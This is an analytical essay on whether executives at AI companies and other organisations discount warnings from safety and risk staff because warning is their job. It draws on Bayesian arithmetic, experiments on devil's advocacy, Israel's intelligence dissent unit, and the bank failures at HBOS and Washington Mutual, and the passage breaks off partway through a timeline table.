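# Whether AI companies discount their safety staff's warnings because warning is their job

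## How a safety warning can lose its weight

An AI company's safety function is the staff whose job is to find, judge and report risks in the company's own products. Safety researchers measure whether a new model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Red teams attack or misuse a system to find its faults before outsiders do. Risk officers gather these findings and advise on whether a product is fit to release. Banks have long had risk officers with much the same task.

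Colleagues are surprised and pay attention when an engineer who built a product calls it dangerous, but a busy executive may hear the same warning from a risk officer as routine, because warning is the officer's job. A role discount occurs when the executive therefore gives the warning less weight than the evidence warrants. Companies have released several AI products over the objections of safety staff. A role discount could explain this, but so could other things, and the explanations are hard to tell apart from outside the company.

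### Who decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that might contribute to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Staff test a model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in speeding up AI research itself. They report what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold to a Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI describes as a "cross-functional team of internal safety leaders". The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose stronger ones. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the decision and may accept whatever risk remains.

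The company deliberately gave the group no veto. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also picks the chair and appoints the members for one-year terms, which it can renew. The group commits to keeping its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse leadership's decisions. In an update on its voluntary commitments for that year's Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) described this as authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. The rules are still current. When the company published OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which matches its practices to new legal duties in California and the European Union, it called the older framework the foundation of its approach.

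People who can only make recommendations depend on being believed. Under these rules, if a safety adviser fails to persuade the chief executive, only a board committee can still intervene, and only if it learns of the disagreement and chooses to act. The outcome can therefore depend on how seriously one person takes a warning.

### Four reasons a warning may change nothing

Suppose a risk officer warns against a launch and the company launches on the planned day. At least four things could have happened.

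- The warning never reached the person who decides. A manager in between softened it, or it arrived too late.
- The decider heard it and applied a role discount.
- The decider heard it and rightly gave it little weight, because this officer warns about almost everything.
- The decider believed it and went ahead anyway, because speed, money or some other aim mattered more. That is an override.

A better reporting line would help when a warning gets lost before it reaches the decider, but not when the decider overrides it. More credibility wouldn't help with an override either, because the decider already accepts what the officer says. An officer with a poor record can earn more trust by warning less often. But if the officer's warnings are discounted because warning is their job, doing so would only suppress good warnings.

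Companies sometimes write rules in advance that let competition affect their safety decisions. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival.

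### A worked example

The difference between a role discount and a deserved one comes down to arithmetic. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, has a convenient form in odds:

odds of danger after a warning = odds of danger before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strong a warning is as evidence of danger. It is how many times as likely the source is to warn when there is danger as when there is none.

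Suppose 5% of launches of some kind would do serious harm, so the odds that one is dangerous are 1 to 19. A careful officer warns before 90% of the dangerous launches and 10% of the safe ones, which is the officer's false-alarm rate. The likelihood ratio is 90/10, or 9. After a warning, the odds of danger are therefore 9 to 19, a probability of 9/28, or about 32%.

A habitual objector warns before 95% of the dangerous launches and 80% of the safe ones. This objector misses fewer dangers than the careful officer, but the likelihood ratio is only 95/80, about 1.19, so a warning raises the probability of danger from 5% to only about 6%. Out of 2,000 launches, 100 are dangerous. The careful officer issues 280 warnings, 90 of them before dangerous launches. The habitual objector issues 1,615 warnings, 95 of them before dangerous launches.

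| Source | Chance of harm after a warning | Chance of harm after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Careful officer | 32% | 0.6% |
| Habitual objector | 6% | 1.3% |

Suppose serious harm is ten times as bad as a delay, and a delay would prevent it. If the chance of harm is p, the expected loss is 10p delays from launching and one delay from waiting, so waiting is better when p is above 10%. The manager should therefore wait after the careful officer's warning, when the chance of harm is 32%, and launch after the habitual objector's, when it is 6%. The role discount is the mistake of treating the careful officer as the habitual objector, and it leads the manager to launch when the evidence supports a delay.

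The manager doesn't have to be wildly wrong about the false-alarm rate for the careful officer's warning to lose its effect. With these figures, the warning stops changing the decision once the manager puts the rate above about 43%, so a vague impression that safety staff object to half of everything is enough.

A different manager might trust the careful officer completely and accept the 32%, but think the harm would be only twice as bad as a delay. Waiting would then be the better choice only if the risk were above 50%, so this manager launches too. The officer, the warning and the launch are the same as before, but this manager has overridden the warning without discounting it. Anyone who knows only that the officer warned and the company launched cannot tell which manager was in charge, even after seeing how the launch turned out. At a 32% risk, about two in three launches go well, so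 a smooth launch does not show that the manager was right to proceed, nor does a disaster show that anyone discounted the warning.

The column for silence shows why it matters when a warning doesn't reach a manager. A manager who relies on a careful officer and hears nothing will sensibly lower the estimate from 5% to 0.6%. If someone lower down has stopped a warning, that manager has a worse estimate of the danger than a manager with no safety staff.

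### Why listeners discount

The mistake could arise through what psychologists call the discounting principle, which Harold Kelley proposed in the early 1970s. It holds roughly that people give a cause less credit for an event to the degree that other causes are present, as Rosenfield and Stephan (1977) restate it in *When discounting fails*. Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2010), in *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*, give the example of someone with a new sprinkler who sees wet grass and concludes that the sprinkler ran overnight, then reads that it rained and becomes less sure. A safety officer's warning likewise has two possible causes, the danger and the job. Because the job is always present, the listener always has another explanation for the warning.

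Khemlani and Oppenheimer distinguish two ways that learning of one cause can lower belief in another. If news of the rain returns the owner's belief in the sprinkler to its level before the grass looked wet, the rain has explained the sprinkler away. If belief drops below that level, they call it discounting. The manager in the worked example started at 5% and should return to 5% if the officer's job explains the warning completely. A lower figure would make sense only if the officer were more likely to warn about a safe launch than a dangerous one. A manager who feels reassured because the usual people are complaining has therefore lowered their estimate of the danger further than Bayes' rule allows.

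Khemlani and Oppenheimer cite some researchers who think people discount too little in practice, some who think they discount too much and one who thinks they get it about right. They also report a critique by McClure, who argued in 1998 that many of the effects vanish once experimenters stop making people trade off person against situation on a single scale. In one of Khemlani and Oppenheimer's examples, authors whose manuscript a journal has rejected protect their self-esteem by telling themselves that the reviewer disliked it because the reviewer holds a rival theory. A product team could similarly tell itself that a red team reported a fault only because finding faults is the red team's job.

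Rosenfield and Stephan found a limit to the effect. They had 120 students read about the temperament of a man called Bob and his encounter group's attitude to open hostility, then watch a video of him insulting another member. Knowing that the group strongly approved of hostility should have led the students to blame Bob's temperament less, but it did not. In a second experiment, 119 students each learned about only one of the two causes. The researchers concluded that discounting may occur only for causes about which people have no prior information. Companies are very different from encounter groups, but if the finding carries over, a role discount should be strongest where the decision-maker knows the officer's job but has seen none of the evidence, as when an executive receives a one-line summary without the test results behind it.

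An experiment that Eagly, Wood and Chaiken published in 1978 is closer to the safety officer's predicament. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes it. Participants read about a small town whose main industry could either overhaul its waste disposal at some financial risk or change slowly and risk ruining a river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech for the environmental side. Some participants learned that the lawyer had past ties to either environmental interests or industry. When the ties were to environmental interests, participants thought the lawyer sincere but were less persuaded than when the ties were to industry. They thought the lawyer's view of the facts was skewed, which the researchers call a knowledge bias. Other participants learned what the audience wanted to hear. When the speech matched the audience's views, participants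 suspected the lawyer of shading the truth, which is called a reporting bias, and also thought the lawyer insincere.

The knowledge bias can lead an executive to discount a warning even from a safety officer known for honesty. The executive may think that the officer means every word, but that anyone who spends all day looking for danger would believe the same thing. The lawyer with the environmental past was discounted despite being sincere. The bias therefore complicates the hope that authentic dissent, from someone known to believe it, will fare better than the assigned dissent of a devil's advocate.

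The evidence is limited. Wood assumed that people rely on cues about the speaker when a topic does not involve them and their opinion has no consequences. An executive with a launch date is in nearly the opposite position and has good reason to read the report. The results also vary. In a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano that Wood cites, a speaker who argued as expected lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker about whom people had no expectations.

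### How much a biased adviser should count

Political scientists and economists have studied how much a rational listener should discount advice. In 1985, Randall Calvert used a model of a decision-maker with imperfect advice to show that such a person can have good reason to seek out a like-minded source. In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) draws on the same model to argue that when a biased adviser makes an unexpected recommendation, such as a hawk advising against an attack, a leader learns something that a neutral adviser could not provide.

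Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, put this in a form simple enough to calculate with. An expert who knows the answer reports it, and an expert who does not know gives a favourite answer instead. A report against the expert's leaning can then come only from knowledge, and it settles the question. A report in line with the leaning could come from either kind of expert. The listener should follow it against a prior belief only if

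λ < (1 − π) / π

where π is the listener's prior confidence in the opposite answer and λ is how often the expert gives the favourite answer when it is false. For an expert who leans towards warning, λ is the false-alarm rate. A manager who is 95% sure that a launch is safe should heed such an expert only if λ is below about 5%. But that limit treats a needless delay and a harmful launch as equally bad mistakes. With the ten-to-one costs of the worked example, it rises to about 47%. So a manager cannot call an adviser too alarmist to be useful without first saying what a disaster would cost.

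The same reasoning makes an all-clear valuable when it comes from someone who usually objects. In the worked example, the habitual objector's silence cuts the estimated risk from 5% to 1.3%, a much larger change than the objector's warnings produce. A product enthusiast's request for a delay is also informative, because enthusiasts rarely ask for one.

Montanari and Nunnari tested their model on 201 people, who chose one of two experts with opposite leanings to consult and then guessed the colour of a ball from an urn. When the experts were equally reliable, 66% to 70% of choices went to the one who leaned towards the likelier colour, which is the best choice in their model. When the expert who leaned towards the less likely colour was more reliable, about 76% of choices went to that expert, even when the other colour was so much likelier that the advice should not have changed the guess.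 People who had a figure for reliability used it, if anything too much. An executive seldom has such a figure for a risk officer, and the officer's job title is a poor guide to reliability.

An executive who is keen enough on a project will also go ahead over the objection of an unbiased adviser. In *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997), a project has an unknown merit, and the decision-maker and the adviser each add a personal leaning for or against it. If the merit is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and +10, a neutral adviser's "no" lowers the expected merit from 0 to −5, which stops the project when the decision-maker's leaning in favour is 2. A "no" from an adviser with a leaning of −8 does not stop it, because that adviser objects to nearly everything and the objection lowers the expected merit only to −1. This is the deserved discount again.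 If the decision-maker's leaning is 6 instead, the decision-maker still believes the neutral adviser's "no", but 6 outweighs 5 and the project proceeds, which is an override in the terms used above.

Letterie and Swank also find that a decision-maker who wants only information does best with an adviser of the same leaning. Taken at face value, this would have executives who are eager to launch appoint safety advisers who are eager too. Che and Kartik (2007), in *Opinions as Incentives*, reach a different answer because advisers in their model have to look for the information. An adviser who disagrees with the boss has more reason to look, but also more reason to withhold what they find, and on balance some disagreement is best. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study a leader who can consult an aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one,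 or both. The leader drops the better-informed adviser if that adviser's bias is large enough. Finding faults in an AI model is mostly a matter of looking for information, so Che and Kartik's assumptions seem to fit a red team better, and they give a company a reason to hire safety staff who worry more than its executives do and to tolerate their disagreement.

### The case for discounting

Some people openly defend discounting safety staff's warnings. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, did so in a June 2023 essay on the firm's website. *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* (Guzman, 2023) called the essay a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words. Andreessen borrows a distinction that economists draw from Prohibition, between the "Baptists" in a reform movement, who believe in the cause, and the "Bootleggers", who profit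 from it. He suspects that critics of AI who receive a salary or grants for their criticism are Bootleggers, and points to a profession of AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers: "They are paid to be doomers, and their statements should be processed appropriately."

Andreessen does not rest the case on pay alone, conceding that impugning people's motives is not enough and that their arguments need an answer on the merits. Andreessen's answer to those who fear that AI will kill everyone is that their position is unscientific, because they do not say what would falsify it or how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. Andreessen gives this as the reason for questioning their motives as well.

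In the terms of the worked example, Andreessen is claiming that professional worry has a likelihood ratio close to 1. That may be true of some people, and a salary is a fair reason to check. But a company can pay the same salary to an officer who warns before 10% of safe launches and one who warns before 80%, so the salary doesn't show how often an officer raises false alarms. The complaint about falsifiability is stronger, because nobody can work out a false-alarm rate for warnings that no outcome could contradict. It is much weaker against a red team that reports a specific way to make a specific model misbehave, because the builders can test that report themselves. Andreessen was mainly attacking people who campaign publicly for restrictions on AI, though the label "AI risk researcher" could also cover staff at the companies.

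A natural reply is that companies also pay builders to be optimistic, and venture capitalists profit when technology companies grow. Suppose a product lead declares 95% of safe launches ready, and 80% of dangerous ones. By Bayes' rule, that assurance lowers the estimated risk only from 5% to 4.2%. But discounting both sides equally still favours the builders when the starting estimate is low and launching is the default. A manager who ignores both the warning and the assurance is left with the 5% estimate, below the 10% at which waiting is worthwhile, and so launches.

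### What to ask of each case

A warning followed by a launch fits all four reasons, so telling them apart takes particular facts.

A company can discount a warning because of the source's role only if that person's job includes giving warnings. If the company dismisses a product engineer's warning in the same way, the role cannot be the whole explanation.

To understand why a warning lost its weight, it helps to know whether it reached the person who decided and what reason that person gave for going ahead. A remark that the safety team always says this points to a discount, whether or not it was deserved, while a remark about a rival's launch date points to an override. Stated reasons are not fully reliable, because an executive who knowingly accepted a danger may later find it easier to say that the evidence had looked weak.

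Outsiders need some record of how often the same source had warned before and how many of those warnings were false alarms. Without it, they cannot tell whether a company discounted a warning because warning is the source's job or because it had good reason to doubt it. Companies have little reason to publish such a record.

To judge a case, a reader needs to know what happened afterwards to the product and to the person who gave the warning. Harm after the launch makes it more likely that the warning was sound, but it doesn't show why the warning failed. The cases that become public are also a skewed sample, because people seldom have a reason to sue, resign or talk to a reporter when the predicted harm never happens.

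## Experiments on dissent that is assigned and dissent that is sincere

Psychologists can separate the effect of an objector's role from the effects of her evidence and manner in a laboratory. They have one person object in the same words to different groups, and tell some of the groups that the experimenter asked her to object. If those groups respond differently from the others, the assignment caused the difference.

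The assigned objector in these experiments is usually a devil's advocate. The Catholic Church created the post in 1587 to have someone argue against each candidate for sainthood, and abolished it in 1983. By then managers and intelligence agencies had borrowed the idea to stop groups from agreeing too quickly.

### The same words with and without the assignment

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist, had long doubted that devil's advocates do much good. In 1998, Nemeth and three graduate students at Berkeley began to test them. Two papers came out in 2001, and Nemeth describes both experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

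In the first, *Improving decision making by means of dissent*, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands that ran from "$1 to $75,000" up to more than $525,000. Nemeth picked a case in which people want to pay little, and every participant started below $150,000.

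Each participant saw scripted messages from the other three. Two of them agreed with the participant, and the third either agreed too or argued for high compensation. The objector's arguments were always the same, but some participants understood that the objector really held this view, while others understood that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted how many were original and how many only paraphrased the case or the other messages, and noted which side each thought favoured. People who had faced a sincere objector had the most original thoughts and weighed both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more reasons for the position they already held. Companies appoint devil's advocates to make people examine a plan's weak points, but here the exercise seems to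 have had the opposite effect.

An obvious explanation is that people ignore a devil's advocate because they assume she doesn't mean what she says. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. Groups of four discussed a management problem over eight rounds, again by computer, and an accomplice of the experimenters typed the same objections in every group. The groups differed only in what the other members knew about the accomplice. Each participant then wrote down as many solutions as possible, and the researchers scored the number and quality of the solutions.

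| What the others knew of the objector's own view | Had the experimenter asked her to object? | Effect on the others' solutions |
|---|---|---|
| She believed the objection | No | More solutions, and more creative ones |
| She believed the objection | Yes | No gain |
| She disagreed with the objection | Yes | No gain |
| Nothing | Yes | No gain |

The devil's advocate in the second row is the closest match in this research to a sincere safety researcher. Everyone in the group knew that she had held her view from the start, and she expressed it exactly as the unassigned objector did. Yet she did no better than an advocate who privately agreed with the majority. Nemeth reports that almost everyone had expected the advocate's real opinion to matter, but it made no difference on any measure.

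Doubts about the dissenter's honesty can't explain this. The knowledge bias that Eagly, Wood and Chaiken found with their environmentalist lawyer can't explain it either, because the dissenter had formed her opinion before anyone gave her the task. Nemeth suggests that people treat someone differently when they know she is playing a part, partly because they have no hope of changing her mind. In an interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* (Behavioral Scientist), Nemeth likewise says that you can't argue with a person who is pretending.

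Nemeth also thinks that role-playing fails to show courage. Contradicting three colleagues is uncomfortable, so someone who volunteers to do it probably feels strongly, whereas an assigned objector would speak up regardless. A listener who pays more attention to the volunteer may therefore be using real evidence about how sure each of them is, and assigned critics could deserve some of the discount they get.

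The experiment is limited evidence about warnings because Nemeth and colleagues counted ideas and did not test whether participants believed the objector. A participant could have accepted everything the objector typed and still listed few solutions. Nemeth values dissent mainly because it makes other people think more widely, even when the dissenter is wrong. A safety officer, by contrast, wants to persuade the decision-maker when the danger is real. An executive who postpones a launch after reading a warning has responded well enough, even if the warning prompted no original ideas.

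Nemeth's article also ranks the conditions without giving the size of the differences, so it is hard to say how much less effective dissent is when it is assigned. *Better Than Individuals?* (O'Connor and Nemeth, 2019) repeats that role-played dissent is less effective, but Nemeth co-wrote that review. Better independent evidence comes from a group of German researchers who used a different method.

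### Groups that already disagreed

Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Dieter Frey and their colleagues asked people for their preferences and then formed groups that either agreed or disagreed, so they did not need an accomplice to dissent. For *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey recruited 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations. They formed groups of three in which either all members favoured the same option or one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate.

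The researchers then looked at what information the groups asked for. Groups tend to seek material that supports the option they already like, a form of confirmation bias. Real disagreement prevented this better than a devil's advocate did. Confidence helped explain the effect, which makes sense because a group sure of its choice has little reason to look for evidence against it. The 201 participants formed only 67 groups, or about 17 for each of the four combinations.

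In a review of their work with groups of two to seven people, Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that contrived dissent from a devil's advocate reduced confirmation bias, though less than genuine dissent did. In Nemeth's first experiment, by contrast, the technique seemed to harden people's opinions.

These groups were more like a real meeting than Nemeth's were, since people argued for their own opinions in their own words. But this also means the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of assigning someone to dissent. A member who actually prefers another option may know more about it, argue better or refuse to drop the subject, and any of these could explain why genuine dissent worked better than assigned dissent.

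*Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, used the same method to study decisions. In it, 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. Each member had different information, and identifying the best candidate required combining what all three knew. Groups whose members disagreed beforehand made better choices. A release decision can have the same structure if the product team knows the safeguards and the red team knows the attacks.

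One experiment suggests that assigning someone to dissent can help sincere dissent. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to keep putting money into a losing course. Groups of three divided money between two alternatives over several decisions. Escalation fell in groups that had both disagreement among members from the start and a devil's advocate. The official role seems to have supported a disagreement that already existed, whereas in Nemeth's experiment it removed the effect of a sincere objection. Neither result is strong evidence alone, but together they make it hard to argue that giving someone the job of objecting always weakens the objection.

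### A devil's advocate compared with no critic

Nemeth compares the devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter, but many meetings have no sincere dissenter. Older studies mostly tested whether having a devil's advocate is better than having none, and found that it is. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of the experiments found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in an article comparing in-person groups with groups working by computer, describe more than twenty years of such work. Both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes an alternative plan, had improved on methods that rely on expert advice without built-in conflict.

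Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, gave each member of a team a clue that the others lacked. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed the matter freely, but they also had more personal friction, which the researchers thought might make the decisions harder to carry out. The researchers recommend the technique only for teams already used to constructive criticism.

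These findings conflict with Nemeth's less than they seem to. Someone can respond to a devil's advocate by thinking up more arguments for a plan and still fix the fault that the advocate pointed out. The advocate would then look harmful if researchers counted thoughts but useful if they measured the final judgment, which matters more to a company. On this evidence, a company would be wrong to dissolve its red team just because colleagues pay more attention to spontaneous objections, unless it could count on someone to raise them.

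Sincere disagreement can also do harm. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller, 2018) combined data from 78 articles on top managers who disagreed about their firm's strategy. The disagreement damaged relations among the managers, disrupted their exchange of information and harmed the firm. Reporting a dangerous fault in a product is different from disputing what the company is for. But safety staff and product heads can end up arguing about the company's purpose while they discuss a fault, and then sincerity may not help much.

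### Israel's devil's-advocate department

The experiments last about an hour, while a safety officer may disagree with the same colleagues for years. Israeli military intelligence has tried assigned dissent for much longer. It failed to foresee the attack by Egypt and Syria that began the Yom Kippur War in October 1973, and afterwards it set up a department to challenge its own assessments. American agencies also tried a devil's-advocacy programme after the war, as Marchio (2023) recounts in *Analytical Tradecraft*, but the Israeli department has lasted five decades.

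Yosef Kuperwasser gives a favourable account of the department. Until June 2006 he ran the intelligence directorate's research division, whose work the department criticises. Kuperwasser (2007) writes in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* that the department had experienced and talented officers whom the analysts respected. He reports that its papers went straight to the director of military intelligence and to all major decision-makers, who gave them "strong consideration", and this is as good a reporting line as most safety teams could want.

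Any ordinary analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo against their own department's conclusions. Kuperwasser says that senior officers did not criticise those who did, but analysts seldom wrote one. He suggests that the official assessments may already have included a range of opinions. Contradicting one's own department in writing may also be unpleasant, even if senior officers tolerate it. Whatever the reason, an organisation that relied on volunteers would have received few objections, which is a practical argument for assigning someone to make them.

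Access did not guarantee the devil's advocate influence. During the 2006 war in Lebanon, a missile hit an Israeli naval vessel and killed four people. The crew had not switched on the ship's anti-missile system because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah had such missiles. According to the website Leiden Security and Global Affairs, the devil's advocate had argued from intelligence reports that Hezbollah did.

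*פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate"), a 2023 history of the department by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, is less positive than Kuperwasser. Published by Maarachot, the Israeli military's publishing house, it reports that many people doubt the mechanism, including heads of intelligence research bodies. Kobi Michael's review of the book, *Intelligence Supervision* (INSS, 2024), describes how the work wears down the people who do it. Their purpose is to unsettle the researchers, which strains relations over time. The researchers may come to see them as troublesome or superficial, and sometimes have a point, because a small department cannot know every detail of what a much larger one has produced. The book found that the department was more effective when the intelligence chief trusted its head.

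They also argue against judging the department by how often it is right. In their view, its main benefit is that competition improves the researchers' work. That may be a sensible way to run such a department, but it leaves an intelligence chief without the false-alarm rate that would show how seriously to take the next warning.

### The warnings before October 7

In September 2023, shortly before Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, the department's head warned four times that Hamas might soon start a confrontation. *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* (The Times of Israel) cites a report by the Israeli broadcaster Channel 12, which quoted a letter the unnamed officer wrote on December 3. The officer sent out papers on September 21 and 26, made the same case at an annual intelligence conference on the 26th, and repeated it the next day in a debate before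 the head of military intelligence. The prevailing view was that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza, but the officer argued that it had reasons to act, above all Israel's progress towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and signs of recovery in the Palestinian Authority.

According to the officer, the papers went to all decision-makers in the army and the government, so the warning reached them. The officer wrote this account two months after the attack and had an obvious interest in having given a clear warning, but it should be possible to check the account against the dated papers. The account does not include the recipients' reasons for keeping to their view.

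They ignored other people's warnings as well as the official pessimist's. Numerous junior analysts and border sentries raised the alarm, according to IDA, an American defence research institute. Lawfare describes a young non-commissioned officer who wrote three warnings in six months about Hamas exercises that simulated raids on civilians and military targets. Reporting danger is part of a sentry's job, so the comparison is imperfect, but nobody had assigned these people to contradict the official assessment. Lawfare's explanation, that senior officers did not take juniors seriously, doesn't explain why they ignored the official pessimist, who headed a department and had direct access to the top. A firm belief that Hamas was deterred would explain both failures, though they may also have discounted the official pessimist's warnings because giving them was part of the job.

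The department's duties also made its warnings weak evidence. Kuperwasser says that it regularly opposed the analysts' conclusions and wrote papers about sudden changes for the worse even when the defence establishment thought them unlikely. If it would have produced a pessimistic paper in any September, whatever Hamas was planning, then the paper's existence was not evidence of danger, and only the arguments and evidence inside it could change anyone's estimate. An office that must always object ensures that somebody makes the case for danger, but a busy official who has learned to expect its papers might not read them closely.

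### How far the findings apply to AI safety staff

An experimenter tells a devil's advocate which side to take, while an AI company usually asks its safety staff to find out whether a model is dangerous. They can conclude that it is not, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend release. When staff who often approve launches object to one, the objection itself is informative, unlike a devil's advocate's, which is assigned in advance. They can also be persuaded, so Nemeth's point that arguing with an actor is futile should not apply to them. The danger is that executives treat them as devil's advocates anyway, perhaps because their approvals attract less notice than their objections.

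A red team is closer to the experiments because the company tells it to attack. Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie have recommended red teaming as a stronger form of devil's advocacy, but Nemeth argues that it too often lacks authenticity, as devil's advocacy does. Her criticism seems right for a team that debates a business plan but less convincing for one that attacks software. If the red team gets a model to give instructions for a weapon, the builders can repeat the attack, and it will work or fail regardless of what the attackers believe. The builders' attitude to the red team can matter more in the next step, when someone has to judge how likely real users are to find the same attack and how much harm they could do with it.

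The people and stakes also differ. Many of the participants in this research were students, though Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey used working adults, and *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) studied fast-rising middle managers. Participants in Nemeth's groups knew almost nothing about the objector and lost nothing by ignoring her. An executive may have worked with a safety officer for years, and has a product to ship. Over that time, the officer could build a reputation for accuracy, or the long acquaintance could produce the weariness that the Israeli department's historians describe.

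None of these experiments directly measured whether managers give less credit to a warning from someone whose job is to warn. A suitable test would give executives the same report of a dangerous fault, telling some that it came from a safety researcher and others that it came from a product engineer who found the fault by chance. It would also tell them how often each source had raised false alarms, with the same record for both. If the executives delayed the launch less often for the safety researcher, that would be a role discount. If the difference appeared only when the experimenters left out the records, the executives would be guessing the false-alarm rate from the job title, and a company could correct the guess by keeping a record and showing it to them.

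## Risk officers who warned at HBOS and Washington Mutual

The British bank HBOS and the American bank Washington Mutual (WaMu) failed within a week of each other in the autumn of 2008. Both had spent years expanding their lending, and senior risk officers at both had told them to slow down. Official inquiries later questioned the people involved. At WaMu, investigators also obtained emails and memos from before the crash, including what the chief executive wrote to his risk officer. Neither case isolates the effect of the officer's job on how the warnings were received, as an experiment can, but the people who heard them had real money at stake.

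### Paul Moore at HBOS

Paul Moore, a barrister, was head of regulatory risk at HBOS from 2002 to 2005, according to The Independent. *Crosby resigns from FSA following HBOS allegations* reports that he oversaw executives' compliance with the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, and reported to the chief financial officer. The FSA required banks to fill this role, so warning was part of his job.

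In February 2009, Moore sent a memo to a committee of MPs investigating the crisis. Kamakura's *A Case Study in Risk Management Failure* reproduces it in full. Moore wrote that he had known the bank was "going too fast" and disliked being challenged, and that he had told the board to slow down. StrategicRisk's *A senior risk officer warned that the bank was moving too fast* quotes evidence in which he compared his work to trying to slow an oil tanker from a rowing boat. News Sniffer's *HBOS executives 'threatened' colleagues who questioned risk-taking* reports that he later told a second parliamentary inquiry that executives had threatened and sworn at colleagues investigating the bank's risks.

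Moore said that the chief executive, James Crosby, personally fired him in November 2004, after he had presented critical research to the audit committee and the board. Crosby said the job had become redundant. Moore told The Herald that this was impossible, because the regulator required the role. The bank therefore still needed someone to do the work, but that doesn't explain why it replaced Moore. The new group risk director, Jo Dawson, came from the sales side of the bank and, Moore complained, had never managed risk.

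HBOS rejected Moore's account, relying on a 2005 review by the accounting firm KPMG that had not upheld his claims. The review is weak evidence that Moore was wrong, because KPMG was also the bank's auditor and had an interest in keeping it as a client. The review came too late to explain his dismissal, but it gave any director still unsure about his warnings a reason to disbelieve them that was unrelated to his job. Crosby was deputy chairman of the FSA when Moore's memo came out, and resigned soon afterwards.

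The collapse of HBOS fits Moore's general warning about speed well, but it doesn't confirm his detailed findings, which were about a different part of the business. Property Week reported that his evidence concerned a "driven" sales culture, in which staff could easily sell bond funds and credit insurance to people who neither understood nor needed them. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards later traced the bank's failure to other divisions. In UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management"* (2013), the commission's chairman said that losses in the Corporate, International and Treasury divisions would have made the bank insolvent even without its funding problems.

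According to Bright Law's *Case study*, the commission was scathing about the risk function. It found that risk staff had lower status than the lending divisions, and that successive group risk directors lacked experience in risk and expected to make their careers elsewhere in the bank. That gave the directors a good reason not to obstruct divisions they might later work for. *The failure of HBOS plc*, a 2015 report by the FCA and PRA, the two regulators that succeeded the FSA, reached a similar view. It blamed a board with too little knowledge of banking and a strategy built on growth and market share, which neither the board nor the control functions effectively challenged.

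The best-supported explanation at HBOS is that the risk function was too weak to get its warnings heard. The emphasis on growth suggests that executives may also have gone ahead despite warnings they believed, but the inquiries' conclusions don't settle whether they believed Moore. Nothing here shows that anyone doubted him because of his job. Executives who swore at investigators evidently found them a nuisance, but they could have felt that way even if they believed the findings. A risk director from sales could not easily have been dismissed as a professional worrier, but by the commission's account, the directors who followed Moore offered little challenge.

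### A chief executive who agreed with the warning

The evidence on WaMu is much fuller. Congressional staff interviewed executives and read their correspondence for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011). In January 2005, management presented the board with a "Higher Risk Lending Strategy", under which WaMu would make fewer ordinary fixed-rate mortgages and more loans of three riskier kinds: home equity loans, subprime loans to people with poor credit, and "option ARMs" (adjustable-rate mortgages whose borrowers could pay less than the interest due and let the debt grow). WaMu sold many of its loans to investors, who paid more for the risky ones. In 2005 it gained $1.50 on every $100 of subprime loans it sold, compared with 19 cents on every $100 of fixed-rate loans.

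Jim Vanasek was the chief risk officer at the time, and Kerry Killinger was chairman and chief executive.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2004 | Vanasek warns mortgage staff that house prices cannot keep outrunning incomes |
| January 2005 | The board receives the Higher Risk Lending Strategy |
| February 2005 | Vanasek tells the executive committee that this is "exactly the wrong point" to take more risk |
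| March 2005 | Killinger writes to Vanasek that the housing market looks like a bubble |
| June 2005 | Killinger tells the board that Long Beach, WaMu's subprime lender, should grow from $30 billion of loans that year to $36 billion in 2006 |
| December 2005 | Vanasek retires and Ronald Cathcart replaces him |
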